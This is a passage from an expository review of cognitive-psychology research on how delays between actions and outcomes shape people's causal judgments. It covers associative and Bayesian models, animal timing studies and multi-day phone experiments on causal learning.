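These results need some caution because the experimenters could decide who heard the digits but not who became aware. The digits by themselves made no reliable difference to how well people chose. People who learned the game badly would also be less able to name the best colours, so comparing aware and unaware players partly compares good learners with poor ones. That can't easily explain why the unaware players learned the two choices in the opposite order, though. The odds in the game also made the first choice easier for anyone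 keeping a deliberate count, so deliberate learners might not learn it first in a game where it mattered less.

Fu and Anderson's later journal article, also called *Solving the credit assignment problem* (2008), reports two studies with and without a secondary memory task and reaches the same conclusion about the order of learning.

In 2011, Matthew Walsh and John Anderson recorded the brain's electrical activity at the scalp to study how people assign credit for an outcome to earlier decisions. People made two decisions in each round and learned the result after the second. The first decision led to an intermediate state that helped predict how the round would end. The feedback-related negativity, a brief signal that normally follows bad news, appeared after bad results and also after intermediate states that made a bad result likely. This suggests that people treated the intermediate state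 as feedback and could learn from it about their first decision before the round ended.

The row of Xs in Reed's experiments may have raised ratings of a key press with a delayed outcome in the same way. Intervening events can therefore help people judge cause when they are consequences of the action, but mislead them when they are other possible causes of the outcome.

Neither Fu and Anderson nor Walsh and Anderson studied any choice earlier than the second-to-last. Their experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of elapsed time, because the main thing separating the first choice from the result was another choice.

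### Using delays to decide what caused one outcome

Most of the experiments so far asked for general judgments. In 2020, Stephan and colleagues proposed a way to calculate a singular judgment when a person already knows that either of two events could have caused the outcome. Their method builds on Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick's 2005 formula, which used only the strengths of the causes and so could not be used to distinguish Suzy's rock from Billy's.

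Mary's headache might have come from either the medicine or the yoga. Suppose that the medicine causes a headache 80% of the time and the yoga 50% of the time, that they act independently, and that nothing else could be responsible. Their strengths are m = 0.8 and y = 0.5. The probability that the medicine caused this headache is then

m(1 − αy) / (m + y − my)

The denominator is the probability that at least one of the two events would produce a headache, which is 0.9 here. The numerator is the probability that the medicine would produce one, minus the probability that both would and the yoga would act first. The new quantity, α, is the probability that the yoga would act first if both would produce a headache.

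If the medicine always acts first, α is 0 and the probability that it caused the headache is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. If the yoga always acts first, α is 1 and the probability falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The medicine is equally strong in both cases, and only the timing differs. For two throwers who never miss, m and y are both 1. Suzy's rock arrives first, so the formula gives a probability of 1 that she broke the bottle and 0 that Billy did.

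α depends on when the events happen and how long each usually takes to work. If Mary took the medicine at 9 o'clock and it needs two hours, it would act at 11. If she did yoga at 10 and it needs half an hour, it would act at 10:30, so the yoga would act first even though it started later. If the yoga needed three hours, the medicine would act first, although the order of the two events is the same. When the delays vary from one occasion to the next, α falls between 0 and 1.

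Stephan and colleagues tested the formula in four experiments and found that people combined the causes' strengths, starting times and usual delays as it predicts. Adults can evidently use a delay as evidence instead of simply counting it against the slower cause, as they did in Schlottmann's study with the toys.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the person knows the delays. Someone with no idea how long the medicine takes has no value for α and may instead choose the event closest to the headache. The formula also includes only two candidates, and each further event in the gap adds another strength and another delay to know.

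### Blame for early and late events

When a chain of events or the actions of several people lead to an outcome, people tend to blame some of them more than others. How much blame an event gets depends partly on its position in the sequence.

In a scenario from a 1990 study by Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram, two people each toss a coin and both win $1,000 if the coins match. The first gets heads and the second gets tails, so neither wins. Neither player controls how their coin lands, and the result depends equally on both tosses. Yet most people expected the second player to feel more guilty, and expected the first to blame the second more than the second would blame the first.

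In 1997, Barbara Spellman proposed that people credit each event according to how much it changes the probability of the final outcome. In a game that two players win if their coins match, the chance of winning is 50% before either toss. It is still 50% after the first player gets heads, and drops to 0 when the second gets tails. The whole change occurs at the second toss, which would explain why people blame the second player.

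The same idea can make an early event more important. Suppose a man is driving to a sale, with a 10% chance of arriving too late. A flat tyre raises this to 70%, and the traffic he meets because of the repair raises it to 90%. The tyre added 60 percentage points and the traffic 20, so the tyre should get most of the blame. A 1987 study by Gary Wells, Brian Taylor and John Turtle used a story like this, in which one mishap led to another. When people imagined how things might have turned out better, they tended to change the first mishap.

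In most of these studies, people tend to favour the last event when the events are independent of one another, like the coin tosses, and the first when each event brings about the next. But in a 2008 study by Lagnado and Shelley Channon, people rated the events in chains that ended badly, and they gave later events higher ratings for both cause and blame. They also rated deliberate actions higher than accidents or physical events, regardless of their place in the chain. The results may differ from those of the 1987 study partly because asking people what they would change invites them to go back to where the trouble started, whereas asking them to rate each event separately does not.

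Spellman's proposal also implies that an event should get no blame if the outcome was already certain when it happened. Suppose a team of three wins only if all three players succeed, and each has a 50% chance of success. If the first two succeed, the team's chance of winning is 50% when the third player starts, and her failure reduces it to zero. If the first player fails, the chance is already zero when the third player starts, so she cannot change it.

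Tobias Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this in 2012 with a team challenge in which three players took turns. As Spellman's account predicts, people gave the last player less credit or blame when the team's result was already settled. But they still blamed her more when she played badly than when she played well. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people consider both whether a contribution made a difference and whether it would have made one if things had gone otherwise. For example, the last player's failure would have lost the game if the others had succeeded.

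Their second experiment separated the order in which events happened from the order in which players learned of them. Participants blamed the last player less only if she had known that the result was already settled when she played. They took order into account more carefully than participants in the virus experiment did with the order of infections, perhaps because it is easy to see who knew what in a game with three or four players, and people are used to considering this when they blame someone.

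These studies of blame varied the order of events, whether one event led to another and what the people involved knew, but mostly did not vary how much time passed. Someone reading about the coin tosses learns of both within seconds, even if the story puts a week between them. In a real accident, the last event is normally also the closest in time to the harm, so a tendency to blame it could come from its place in the order or its closeness in time. To separate the two, a study would have to keep the same events in the same order and lengthen the gaps between them, as Lagnado and Speekenbrink did with their waves and earthquakes.

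## Mathematical models of delay in causal judgment

The experiments suggest several reasons why a delay lowers causal ratings, including fading memory, miscounting, rival events and the belief that a real cause would have acted sooner. A mathematical model needs a rule for how much a delay matters and under what conditions. In associative models, a delay reduces how much people learn from each pairing of action and outcome. In Bayesian models, the delay can be evidence for or against the action being the cause, depending on when people expected the outcome.

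### The associative account

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known associative model in 1972, to describe how animals learn that a signal predicts food or a shock. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, writes that every textbook on associative learning contains some form of its equation. A number V stands for the strength of the link between an event and an outcome, and each trial changes it by

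ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the combined strength of everything present on the trial, which measures how strongly the learner already expects the outcome. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and an outcome follows every action, V rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.49. The gains shrink as the outcome becomes less surprising.

The background is present on every trial, so it competes with the action for strength. In the stomach-ache diary, learning would settle when the background had a strength of 0.25, the probability of an ache without the food, and the background and food together had a strength of 0.75. The food's own strength would then be 0.50, which equals ΔP.

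The equation has no term for time. The simplest way to add a delay is to make α smaller, as Shanks and Dickinson proposed in 1987. If α is 0.2 for an immediate outcome and 0.1 for a delayed one, V is 0.89 after ten immediate pairings and 0.65 after ten delayed ones. After 40 pairings, both values are above 0.98. In this version a delay only slows learning, so practice should remove its effect, but practice did not do so in Buehner and May's tank films.

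The model can predict a permanent loss if we add the assumption that a delay weakens learning from outcomes but not from failures. For a key that works 75% of the time, V would then settle at 0.60 instead of 0.75, however long people practised.

Another way to model a delay is to let the memory of the action fade. In reinforcement learning, this fading memory is called an *eligibility trace*. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* explains that a learner without a trace needs many repetitions before credit reaches actions far from the reward, as with the red and yellow choices described earlier. With a trace, one reward can credit a whole sequence of actions at once.

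If the trace halves every 3 seconds and ratings are proportional to what remains, ratings would fall to 40% of their no-delay level after 4 seconds, 16% after 8 and 2% after 16. In Shanks and Pearson's table, the working bar kept 29%, 16% and 5% of its advantage at those delays. The model roughly matches the shape of this decline, but the test is weak because the 3-second half-life was chosen to fit four averages from 16 students.

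### What the associative account cannot explain

In both versions, the loss depends only on the length of the delay, so neither explains why a delay did not weaken causal judgments when people thought a switch controlled an energy-saving bulb. People's preference for regular delays is also hard to explain with either version, because a fading trace, like the weakening pairings described earlier, predicts stronger causal judgments when delays vary.

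Gallistel also objects that the equation needs trials, and ordinary time isn't divided into them. In an experiment that Rescorla published in 1968, rats received shocks at random moments, about 0.26 a minute. To apply their equation, Rescorla and Wagner had to divide the session into imaginary two-minute trials, of which about 40% contained a shock. With one-second trials, only about 0.4% would have contained one. As the trials get shorter, the number of shocks stays the same but the number of trials without a shock grows without limit, so every probability of a shock per trial shrinks towards zero.

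According to Gong and colleagues, Samuel Gershman proposed in 2024 that a learner could use the associative Rescorla–Wagner method to update estimates of how often outcomes occur per minute, instead of whether one occurs on a trial. This removes the need for trials, but does not explain why a story about a light bulb should change people's causal judgments.

### Comparing two explanations of one outcome

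Gong and colleagues treat causal judgment as a choice between two explanations, one in which only the background produces outcomes and one in which the candidate cause does too. A Bayesian learner favours the explanation under which the observed events are more probable.

The model assumes that background outcomes occur at random, at a constant average rate. The waiting time for the next outcome then follows an *exponential distribution*, which is memoryless, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change how much longer one should expect to wait. If a lamp flashes by itself once a minute on average, someone who has already waited a minute should still expect to wait another minute. So if pressing a key has no effect, the wait for the next flash follows the same distribution after a press as from any other moment. A key that does affect the flashes changes the distribution of waits after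 a press.

Suppose someone presses the key and the lamp flashes 2 seconds later. Either the press produced the flash, or the press did nothing and the background produced it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a working key always produces a flash, after a delay that is also exponential and averages 3 seconds.

- If the press produced the flash, the probability density at 2 seconds is (1/3)e^(−2/3), or about 0.171 per second.
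- If the background produced it, the density is (1/60)e^(−2/60), or about 0.0161 per second.

The ratio is about 10.6 to 1 in favour of the press. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now be about 91% sure that the press caused the flash.

| Expected delay | Flash arrives after | Odds that the press produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 10.6 to 1 |
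| 3 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.45 to 1 |
| 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.2 to 1 |

A flash after 12 seconds is evidence against a key that should take 3 seconds and for one that should take 12, although the person sees the same events. The example leaves out the background flashes that would continue even if the key worked. Including them barely changes the odds, which become 10.8, 0.38 and 2.2.

The calculation also gives a reason for the time limit that attribution shift assumes. The odds switch from favouring the press to favouring the background at about 9.5 seconds when the expected delay is 3 seconds, and at about 24 seconds when it is 12 seconds. The limit is also later when background flashes are rarer. If the lamp flashed by itself only once every ten minutes, a person expecting a 3-second delay should credit the press with any flash within 16 seconds. This fits Buehner and May's finding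 that some people judged delayed disks more favourably after a minute in which nothing exploded.

People often do not know how long a cause should take to produce its effect. A Bayesian learner in this position averages over the possibilities. Someone who thinks the key takes either 3 or 12 seconds on average, with equal probability, should put the odds that it works at 7.5 to 1 if the flash comes after 2 seconds and 1.3 to 1 if it comes after 12. The later flash is only weak evidence that the key works, but if the key does work, that flash makes the 12-second average five times as likely as the 3-second one.

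### Why short, regular and expected delays count as evidence

Even with no particular expectation, this kind of learner favours short delays. A delay cannot be less than zero but has no upper limit, so any reasonable spread of expectations gives more weight to small values. Long delays also leave more room for variation. Gong and colleagues calculated what a learner should predict after seeing five delays of 20 time units or five of 100. The prediction was much more precise after the shorter delays, even though both sets were perfectly regular, and a correct prediction is stronger evidence of a causal link when it is more precise.

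To represent regularity, Gong and colleagues use the *gamma distribution* for the delay between a cause and its outcome. With a shape a and a rate b, the probability density of a delay of t seconds is

b^a · t^(a−1) · e^(−bt) / Γ(a)

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average delay is a/b and the variance is a/b². When a is 1, this is the exponential distribution again. Larger values of a describe more regular delays. One way to picture it is as the time a Geiger counter takes to reach a clicks. Each click is unpredictable, but the time taken to reach 50 clicks varies much less, relative to its average, than the time taken to reach one.

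The table below gives the odds for the same lamp and two keys, each with an average delay of 3 seconds. The irregular key has exponentially distributed delays. The regular key has a = 9 and b = 3, so its delays usually fall within about a second of the average.

| Flash arrives after | Irregular key | Regular key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 17 to 1 | 0.026 to 1 |
| 3 seconds | 7.7 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
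| 6 seconds | 3.0 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |

A flash that comes on time is much stronger evidence for the regular key, because that key's probability is concentrated around 3 seconds. These odds multiply over several presses, so people should notice regular delays. In Gong and colleagues' simulations of longer learning periods, the advantage of regular delays grew with more evidence. This fits Greville and Buehner's finding that two extra minutes of practice did not reliably change the benefit of a constant delay. If constant delays only made learning faster, that benefit should fade with practice.

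An outcome can also come too soon for the regular key to be its likely cause. A flash after half a second is evidence of about 39 to 1 against the key having caused it. Similarly, participants in Buehner and McGregor's 2006 experiments gave lower causal ratings to a fast effect when they could see that the mechanism was slow.

A 2024 experiment by Gong and Bramley shows that people with different expectations can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. They used tables of bacteria like those described earlier, but most of the 40 samples in each group were still alive on day 5. In one example, ten samples died in each group, with daily deaths of 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 among treated samples and 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2 among untreated ones. People who believed that the study had ended took the rising deaths among treated samples as a sign that the treatment helped, as Greville and Buehner's participants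 had. People who believed that it was still going on took them as a sign of harm. Gong and colleagues reproduced this reversal by giving the model an expected delay of about 3 days in the first case and 6 in the second.

### Crediting many outcomes at once

When there are many presses and flashes, a learner must also consider which press produced which flash. Gong and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

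The *event-based* version covers every possible way of dividing the flashes between the key and the background. For each division, it multiplies the probabilities of the implied delays by the probability that each press without a flash failed or has yet to take effect, then adds up the results for all divisions. Known rules, such as a limit of one flash per press, can eliminate some divisions. With a single candidate cause, 5 flashes allow up to 32 divisions and 20 flashes allow more than a million.

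The *rate-based* version divides time into short bins and calculates how many flashes to expect in each, without matching flashes to presses. Each press temporarily raises the rate above its base level. This increase builds up, peaks and dies away, and the increases from several presses add together. The model suits causes with many effects, such as polluted water that makes many people ill on different days. It needs less calculation when there are many events, but it cannot use the one-flash rule, and in the simulations it needed more presses before it clearly favoured the key.

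The rate-based version divides time into bins, as the Rescorla–Wagner equation does, but it avoids Gallistel's objection. As the bins get shorter, the chance of a flash in each bin shrinks in proportion under both explanations, so the comparison between them approaches a stable result. Bins that are too long cause problems because a press and its flash can fall into the same bin. Gong and colleagues used one-second bins for most tasks and 0.3-second bins for one task with very short intervals.

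### Timescale invariance

If every interval in the lamp example is four times as long, the lamp flashes by itself once every 240 seconds, the expected delay is 12 seconds and the flash comes 8 seconds after the press. Both probability densities are a quarter of what they were, so their ratio does not change and the odds are still 10.6 to 1. Under this property, called *timescale invariance*, a longer delay does not lower the odds if the other intervals grow in proportion.

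If the delays grow but the lamp still flashes by itself once a minute, the odds fall to 2.9 to 1. Most key-press experiments resemble this second case, because they lengthen the delay without changing the length of the round or the frequency of background flashes. Gong and colleagues confirmed the difference with simulated data, in which the evidence for the cause weakened when only the delay grew, but stayed the same when the length of the session, the gaps between background outcomes and the variation in the delay all grew with it. Lagnado and Speekenbrink's earthquake animations came close to lengthening all of these together.

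Much of the evidence for timescale invariance comes from animals. Gallistel measures the link between a signal and an outcome by its *informativeness*, the average time between outcomes divided by the average time from the signal to the outcome. Suppose that a rat spends six hours in a box, hears a noise and receives a shock one second later. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so the informativeness is 21,600. A single experience like this is strong evidence that the noise predicts the shock. If the ratio is 1, the signal does not help to predict the outcome.

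According to Gallistel, the number of rewards an animal needs before it responds to a signal is about k/(ι − 1), where ι is the informativeness and k depends on the species and the experiment. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a tone and a reward either every 60 seconds or every 600 seconds. The 600-second group learned in about a tenth as many trials, so both groups needed about the same total time. Gallistel gives medians of 92 rewards at an informativeness of 60 and 8.5 at 600. If k is estimated from the 60-second group, the formula predicts about 9 rewards for the 600-second group.

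In *Information, certainty, and learning*, Harris and Gallistel report training 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300 and finding that the ratio predicted how quickly the rats learned. They describe earlier evidence from species other than pigeons as inconclusive. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* reports the same pattern when a tone signals that no food is coming. Animals learned at similar speeds whether the tones and the gaps between them both lasted 20 seconds or both lasted 80.

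These experiments mostly used signals, but Gallistel and Shahan tested actions in *Time-scale invariant contingency yields one-shot reinforcement learning despite extremely long delays* (2024). They first left rats in a chamber for a long time with no lever and no rewards. When a lever appeared, a press produced a reward 2 minutes later in one experiment and 16 minutes later in another. Presses during the delay did nothing. Each rat had a partner that received rewards at the same times, regardless of what the partner did. In most pairs, the rat whose presses produced rewards began to press more often than its partner after a single reward. A trace that halved every 3 seconds would have halved 320 times in 16 minutes, leaving practically nothing to learn from.

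The rats' surroundings were unusually empty, so these results do not mean that a 16-minute delay would be harmless in busier ones. Gallistel's measure can also be calculated backwards from the outcome, by dividing the average time between actions by the average time from an outcome back to the most recent action. This ratio was between 6 and 32 for Gallistel and Shahan's rats, but only about 1.1 (2.6 seconds divided by 2.3) in the 4-second condition of Shanks and Dickinson's experiment with people. A flash in that condition therefore gave almost no information about when the person had last pressed. People still rated the working bar above its control, so they must have used more than the most recent press.

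Gallistel applies the same reasoning to John Garcia's rats, which learned to avoid a flavour when they became ill more than an hour after tasting it. He argues that this gap was short compared with the months they had lived without feeling sick. For a rat with two healthy months behind it, a 75-minute gap gives a ratio of more than 1,000. But relative timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the rats in the 1995 study by Schafe and colleagues learned with a gap of 15 minutes but not with one of 10 seconds, which gives a far higher ratio. Rats that expect illness to take time would behave this way, and a Bayesian model can explain this more easily.

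The ratio also uses only average intervals, so it is the same for a constant 6-second delay as for one that varies around an average of 6 seconds. A cover story does not change it either. Gong and colleagues doubt that associative models of this kind can explain the preference for regular and expected delays. They also doubt that these models can explain the preference for relatively short delays. That second doubt seems too harsh, because a shorter delay raises the ratio.

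Bayesian models can also cover animal learning. In *Continuous time Bayesian causal structure learning*, Vastola (2025) used one to explain why animals respond less to a cue when extra rewards arrive without it. The extra rewards suggest that rewards can occur spontaneously, so the cue may not have caused every reward that followed it. If another cue comes before each extra reward, that ambiguity disappears, and animals no longer respond less to the original cue.

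### The fit to seven sets of human judgments

Gong and colleagues compared their model with people's judgments in seven earlier studies. Five used the earthquakes, the viruses, the bacteria tables, the unfinished bacteria tables, and the devices connected as either a chain or a fork. In the sixth, people watched 20-second clips and judged whether each of two parts of a device produced an effect, prevented it or did neither. In the seventh, they had 45 seconds to activate parts of a device up to six times and work out how the parts were connected.

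The table gives the correlation between the model's answers and people's average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Study | Event-based | Rate-based |
|---|---|---|
| Producing or preventing, regular background | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Producing or preventing, irregular background | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Finding connections, no feedback loops | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Finding connections, with feedback loops | 0.83 | 0.84 |
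| Computer viruses | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Chain or fork | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Bacteria tables | not used | 0.94 |
| Unfinished bacteria tables | not used | 0.76 |

Gong and colleagues had no case-by-case judgments for the earthquakes. There, both versions gave broadly the same pattern of answers as the participants.

These correlations are high for such different tasks, but they are weaker evidence for the model because of how it was fitted. Gong and colleagues adjusted one setting for each study to bring the model's predictions closer to people's answers. They also chose the model's starting expectations, such as the 3 and 6 days for the bacteria, knowing the results they had to explain. For the viruses, they modelled a learner who ignores the instruction that the timing of infections might mislead. The model therefore shows that people's answers make sense if they trusted the timing, but it does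 not explain why they trusted it. The comparison also did not include an associative model fitted to the same judgments, so the good fit does not show that the Bayesian account is better than an associative one.

### The assumption of perfect memory

The model assumes a learner who perceives every interval accurately, remembers every event and can do any amount of calculation. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot do this. They intend the model to describe the problem people face and its best possible solution, not the mental steps people take.

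In the task with feedback loops, a loop made a device produce many more events, which would give a perfect learner more evidence. The event-based version was more accurate for devices with loops, but people were less accurate, and their accuracy fell as the number of events grew, apparently because they could not store or use everything they saw.

People may use shortcuts instead. In Gong and Bramley's study of parts that produced or prevented an effect, a simpler method matched people's judgments better than the full model did. This method considered one connection at a time and used summaries of events close together in time. Gong's doctoral thesis develops similar accounts, in which people make reasonable judgments with limited memory and attention. The rate-based version may describe another shortcut, since it matched people slightly better than the event-based version in the task with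 loops.

Fading memory may therefore still explain part of the effect of delay, as it might in Mutter and colleagues' marked trials. Even perfect timescale invariance in people would not rule it out. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* points out that some theories of human memory are timescale invariant, predicting no change in what people remember when every interval grows in proportion. Memory could work this way if traces faded relative to the spacing of events rather than by a fixed amount each second.

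## Studies with delays of hours and days

The longest delay in the key-press experiments was 16 seconds. Someone who suspects a food or a medicine may wait hours for its effect and has to remember the suspected cause through the distractions of the day. If delays lower causal ratings partly because people forget, delays of hours should lower them far more.

Benjamin Rottman's laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh studies learning on this scale through people's own phones. Participants see one case a day for two or three weeks. The phone tells them whether an imagined cause, such as taking a vitamin, was present and whether an imagined effect, such as a very good mood, occurred. Participants get text messages reminding them to log in, and they cannot look back at earlier days. The laboratory calls this an *ecological momentary experiment*. The cases are clearly separated, as in a trial-based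 procedure, but spread through participants' ordinary lives.

### One case a day

The first study tested only whether people can learn from cases a day apart, with no delay between cause and effect. Willett and Rottman, in *The Accuracy of Causal Learning over Long Timeframes*, analysed the judgments of 413 people, mostly students. Each person saw 24 cases over 24 days, and another 24 with the same pattern back to back in a single session, under a different cover story. They then rated the cause from −1 (strongly prevents the effect) to 1 (strongly produces it). The averages below are approximate because they are midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

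| Pattern in the 24 cases | ΔP | One case a day | Back to back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause produces the effect | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Cause prevents the effect | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| No link, but cause and effect often occur together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| No link, but the effect is common | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Spreading the cases over 24 days made no reliable difference to any of these ratings. Either way, people detected the real links about equally well and also saw links that did not exist (*illusory correlations*). In the third row, the cause and the effect occurred together on 10 of the 24 days, but the effect was just as likely without the cause. People tend to give too much weight to the cases in which both occur.

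People who saw one case a day remembered little about individual days. At the end, Willett and Rottman showed participants the picture that had accompanied each case and asked whether the cause had been present that day and whether the effect had. People got both right 29% of the time after the daily version and 34% after the quick one, when guessing would give 25%. They must have based their ratings on a summary, such as rough totals or an impression that they updated each day.

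The summary people keep of the cases they have seen must include some information about order. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes an experiment with 186 people in which a medicine had no link with a side effect in one half of the cases (ΔP of 0) and a strong link in the other half (ΔP of 0.67). People noticed the change, which they could not have done from totals over all 24 cases or from a single number for the current strength of the link.

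### Delays of up to 21 hours

Zhang and Rottman (2023), in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, then separated the cause from the effect in time. They asked people to imagine having occasional arthritis pain and taking a medicine called Primadine for a different condition. They told participants that some medicines happen to relieve such pain and others make it worse. Over 16 days, participants had to work out whether Primadine relieved the pain, made it worse, or did neither.

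Each case had two parts. In one, the phone showed whether the person had taken Primadine that day. In the other, the person predicted whether they would have pain and then learned whether they did. One group did both parts together, and the others waited about 3, 9 or 21 hours between parts. The 21-hour group learned about the medicine one afternoon and about the pain the next morning. Each part came with a picture of a place or an object, and participants wrote a short story connecting it with the medicine or the pain.

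For half of the participants, pain followed on 6 of the 8 days with the medicine and on 2 of the 8 days without it, a ΔP of 0.5. For the other half, the numbers were reversed, so the medicine relieved pain and ΔP was −0.5. Zhang and Rottman analysed the answers of 200 people, about 50 for each delay.

All four groups learned which way the medicine worked. The next table shows how much the delay weakened their answers. Every measure runs from −1 to 1, with the signs reversed for people whose medicine relieved pain, so a higher number means a stronger belief in the true link. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here a value above 1 favours an effect of delay, and a value below 1 favours no effect.

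| Measure | Estimated change from no delay to 21 hours | Bayes factor, comparing the four groups | Bayes factor, testing for a steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily predictions, cases 2–8 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Daily predictions, cases 9–16 | −0.23 | 5.18 | 13.98 |
| Causal rating halfway through | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Causal rating at the end | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Chance of pain with and without the medicine | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
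| Whether to keep taking the medicine | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Remembered number of days of each kind | −0.13 | 0.41 | 2.07 |

In the second half of the study, people's predictions followed the medicine less closely when the delay was longer (p = .006), but their final causal ratings were almost the same at every delay. These ratings were about 33 times as probable if the delay made no difference as if it did (Bayes factor = 0.03). In the test for a trend, they were about four times as probable if there was no trend as if there was one (Bayes factor = 0.27).

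Zhang and Rottman conclude that long delays slow learning but that people catch up within 16 days. The evidence that people caught up is weaker than the evidence that they learned. If the delay had slowed learning, it should also have lowered the causal rating people gave halfway through, but it had no reliable effect on that rating. Slower learners should also take longer to catch up. With the learning rates of 0.2 and 0.1 used earlier to illustrate the associative model, the gap between the two learners is widest after about six pairings, at 0.27, and is still 0.16 after 16 pairings.

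Forgetting may explain the predictions better. The screen that asked for a prediction did not mention Primadine, so participants had to remember whether they had taken it hours before. The questions at the end named the medicine. Someone who had learned that Primadine caused pain, but sometimes forgot whether that day's case included a dose, would predict badly and still give an accurate final rating. But such forgetting cannot have been very common, because it would also have interfered with what people learned from each outcome.

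A small lasting effect of delay is also possible. All seven estimates in the table are negative, but they come from the same people, so they are not independent. The largest of the end-of-study estimates, for the remembered number of days, is about a quarter of the true ΔP, and the evidence for it is weak. Still, the results show nothing like the steep drop in Shanks and Pearson's experiment.

### Why a day did less harm than a few seconds

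The phone study is consistent with the key-press experiments because its design removed most of the problems that delays cause in those experiments.

The phone paired each report of pain with one report about the medicine, so attribution shift could not lower the ratings. If someone missed the second part of a case, they saw the same case again the next day. Everyone saw 16 complete cases, so a longer delay did not mean less evidence.

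Primadine was the only candidate cause. Participants ate, slept and worked between the two parts of a case, but they knew that none of this could affect an imaginary pain, so these events could not serve as alternative explanations for the outcome.

People in the key-press experiments had to decide how long to wait for a flash. Those in the phone study knew when they would learn about the pain, so they could not give up too early. A medicine can also plausibly take hours to work, and Zhang and Rottman note that if any of their delays was implausible, it was the zero delay. If the longer delays made the link harder to learn but easier to believe, this could have hidden some of the harm from delay.

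Forgetting is the one explanation that the study did not rule out. In the longest condition, people had to remember the medicine overnight, for up to 21 hours. Writing stories helped them by making them pay attention to each case, and may have made the results too optimistic. Zhang and Rottman doubt that the stories mattered much, since each took perhaps 10 to 20 seconds to write and real pain gets far more of a person's attention than an icon on a phone. The study had no group without stories, so it is unknown how much the stories helped.

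The table compares the phone study with three of the experiments on seconds.

| Experiment | Delays | Who matched outcomes with causes | Other possible causes during the delay | Ratings at longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses (Shanks and Pearson) | 0 to 16 seconds | the participant | further presses | much lower |
| Marked key-press trials (Mutter and colleagues) | 1 or 4 seconds | the computer | none | lower |
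| Earthquakes (Lagnado and Speekenbrink) | about 3 or 6 seconds | the participant | equally common at both delays | no reliable change |
| Daily cases (Zhang and Rottman) | 0 to 21 hours | the phone | none | no reliable change at the end |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Both designs had marked cases and a single candidate cause, yet ratings fell when the delay grew from 1 second to 4 in one and hardly changed over 21 hours in the other. Memory that simply fades with each passing second cannot explain both results. Timescale invariance cannot explain the steady ratings in the study with the longer delays, because its cases came once a day in all four groups and only the delay grew. Most likely, people found a 4-second wait strange for a key but a wait of several hours normal for a medicine. The stories may also have contributed, and the two studies differ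 in so many other ways that the comparison cannot settle the matter.

### Two causes over several weeks

Later work by the same laboratory added a rival cause. Suppose someone takes two medicines and sometimes has insomnia. The numbers below come from one of the sets of 24 cases that participants saw.

| | Days with the stronger medicine | Days without it | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the weaker medicine | insomnia on 3 of 3 | insomnia on 3 of 9 | 6 of 12 |
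| Did not take it | insomnia on 6 of 9 | insomnia on 0 of 3 | 6 of 12 |

The weaker medicine raises the chance of insomnia from 67% to 100% on days with the stronger medicine and from 0% to 33% on days without it, so its ΔP is 0.33 in both cases. Over all days, however, insomnia is equally common with and without the weaker medicine, which makes it seem harmless, because the person usually took it on days without the stronger one. To find its effect, people have to compare days that are alike in whether the person took the stronger medicine, which researchers call *controlling* for that medicine.

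*Causal Learning with Two Causes over Weeks*, by Willett and Rottman, first reported the results for 191 people. When judging one medicine, people controlled for the other if they saw the cases back to back, but there was little evidence that they did so when they saw one case a day. Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, reanalysed that experiment and added 398 people who saw only the daily version. The larger group provided clear evidence that people controlled for the other medicine in the daily version too.

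People controlled poorly for the stronger medicine when judging the weaker one. Rottman measured this from the number of days of each kind that people remembered. If they had remembered correctly, the weaker medicine's ΔP would have differed by 0.67 between people for whom it caused the symptom and people for whom it prevented the symptom. In the first experiment, the difference was 0.28 when the cases came back to back and 0.13 when they came daily. Across both experiments, people controlled only about 20–30% as strongly as they should have when the cases were spread over weeks. Even for the stronger medicine, which people could judge correctly without controlling for anything, the difference with daily cases was only about half the correct size.

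People also rated the weaker medicine as less likely to cause the symptom when the other medicine was a strong cause of it, even though the evidence about the weaker medicine was equally good in both cases. Something similar might happen to a slow cause that has a strong, fast rival, but these experiments did not test that, because participants learned about both medicines and the symptom at the same time.

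In Yiwen Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The role of delays and intervening events in causal learning*, people had to learn six or nine possible links between several causes and several effects. According to Rottman's summary, they could do this when the cases came quickly, but learning was much worse over days, even though the links were strong and could be found without controlling for other causes. Rottman writes that the reasons are not yet known. The thesis differs from the earlier phone studies in having both more possible links and delays, so comparing them cannot show which of the two made learning worse.

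### Irregular delays and unplanned questions

Irregular delays of hours or days seem to be untested. Zhang and Rottman's participants sometimes logged in early or late, but they could not learn from this how fast the medicine worked, because they knew the phone would report the pain at a set time. Outside the study, a person has to work out both whether a medicine causes pain and when the pain should come. In experiments with delays of seconds, varying the delay lowered ratings modestly. The effect could be larger over hours, because a wider range of delays leaves room for many more events that could be the cause instead.

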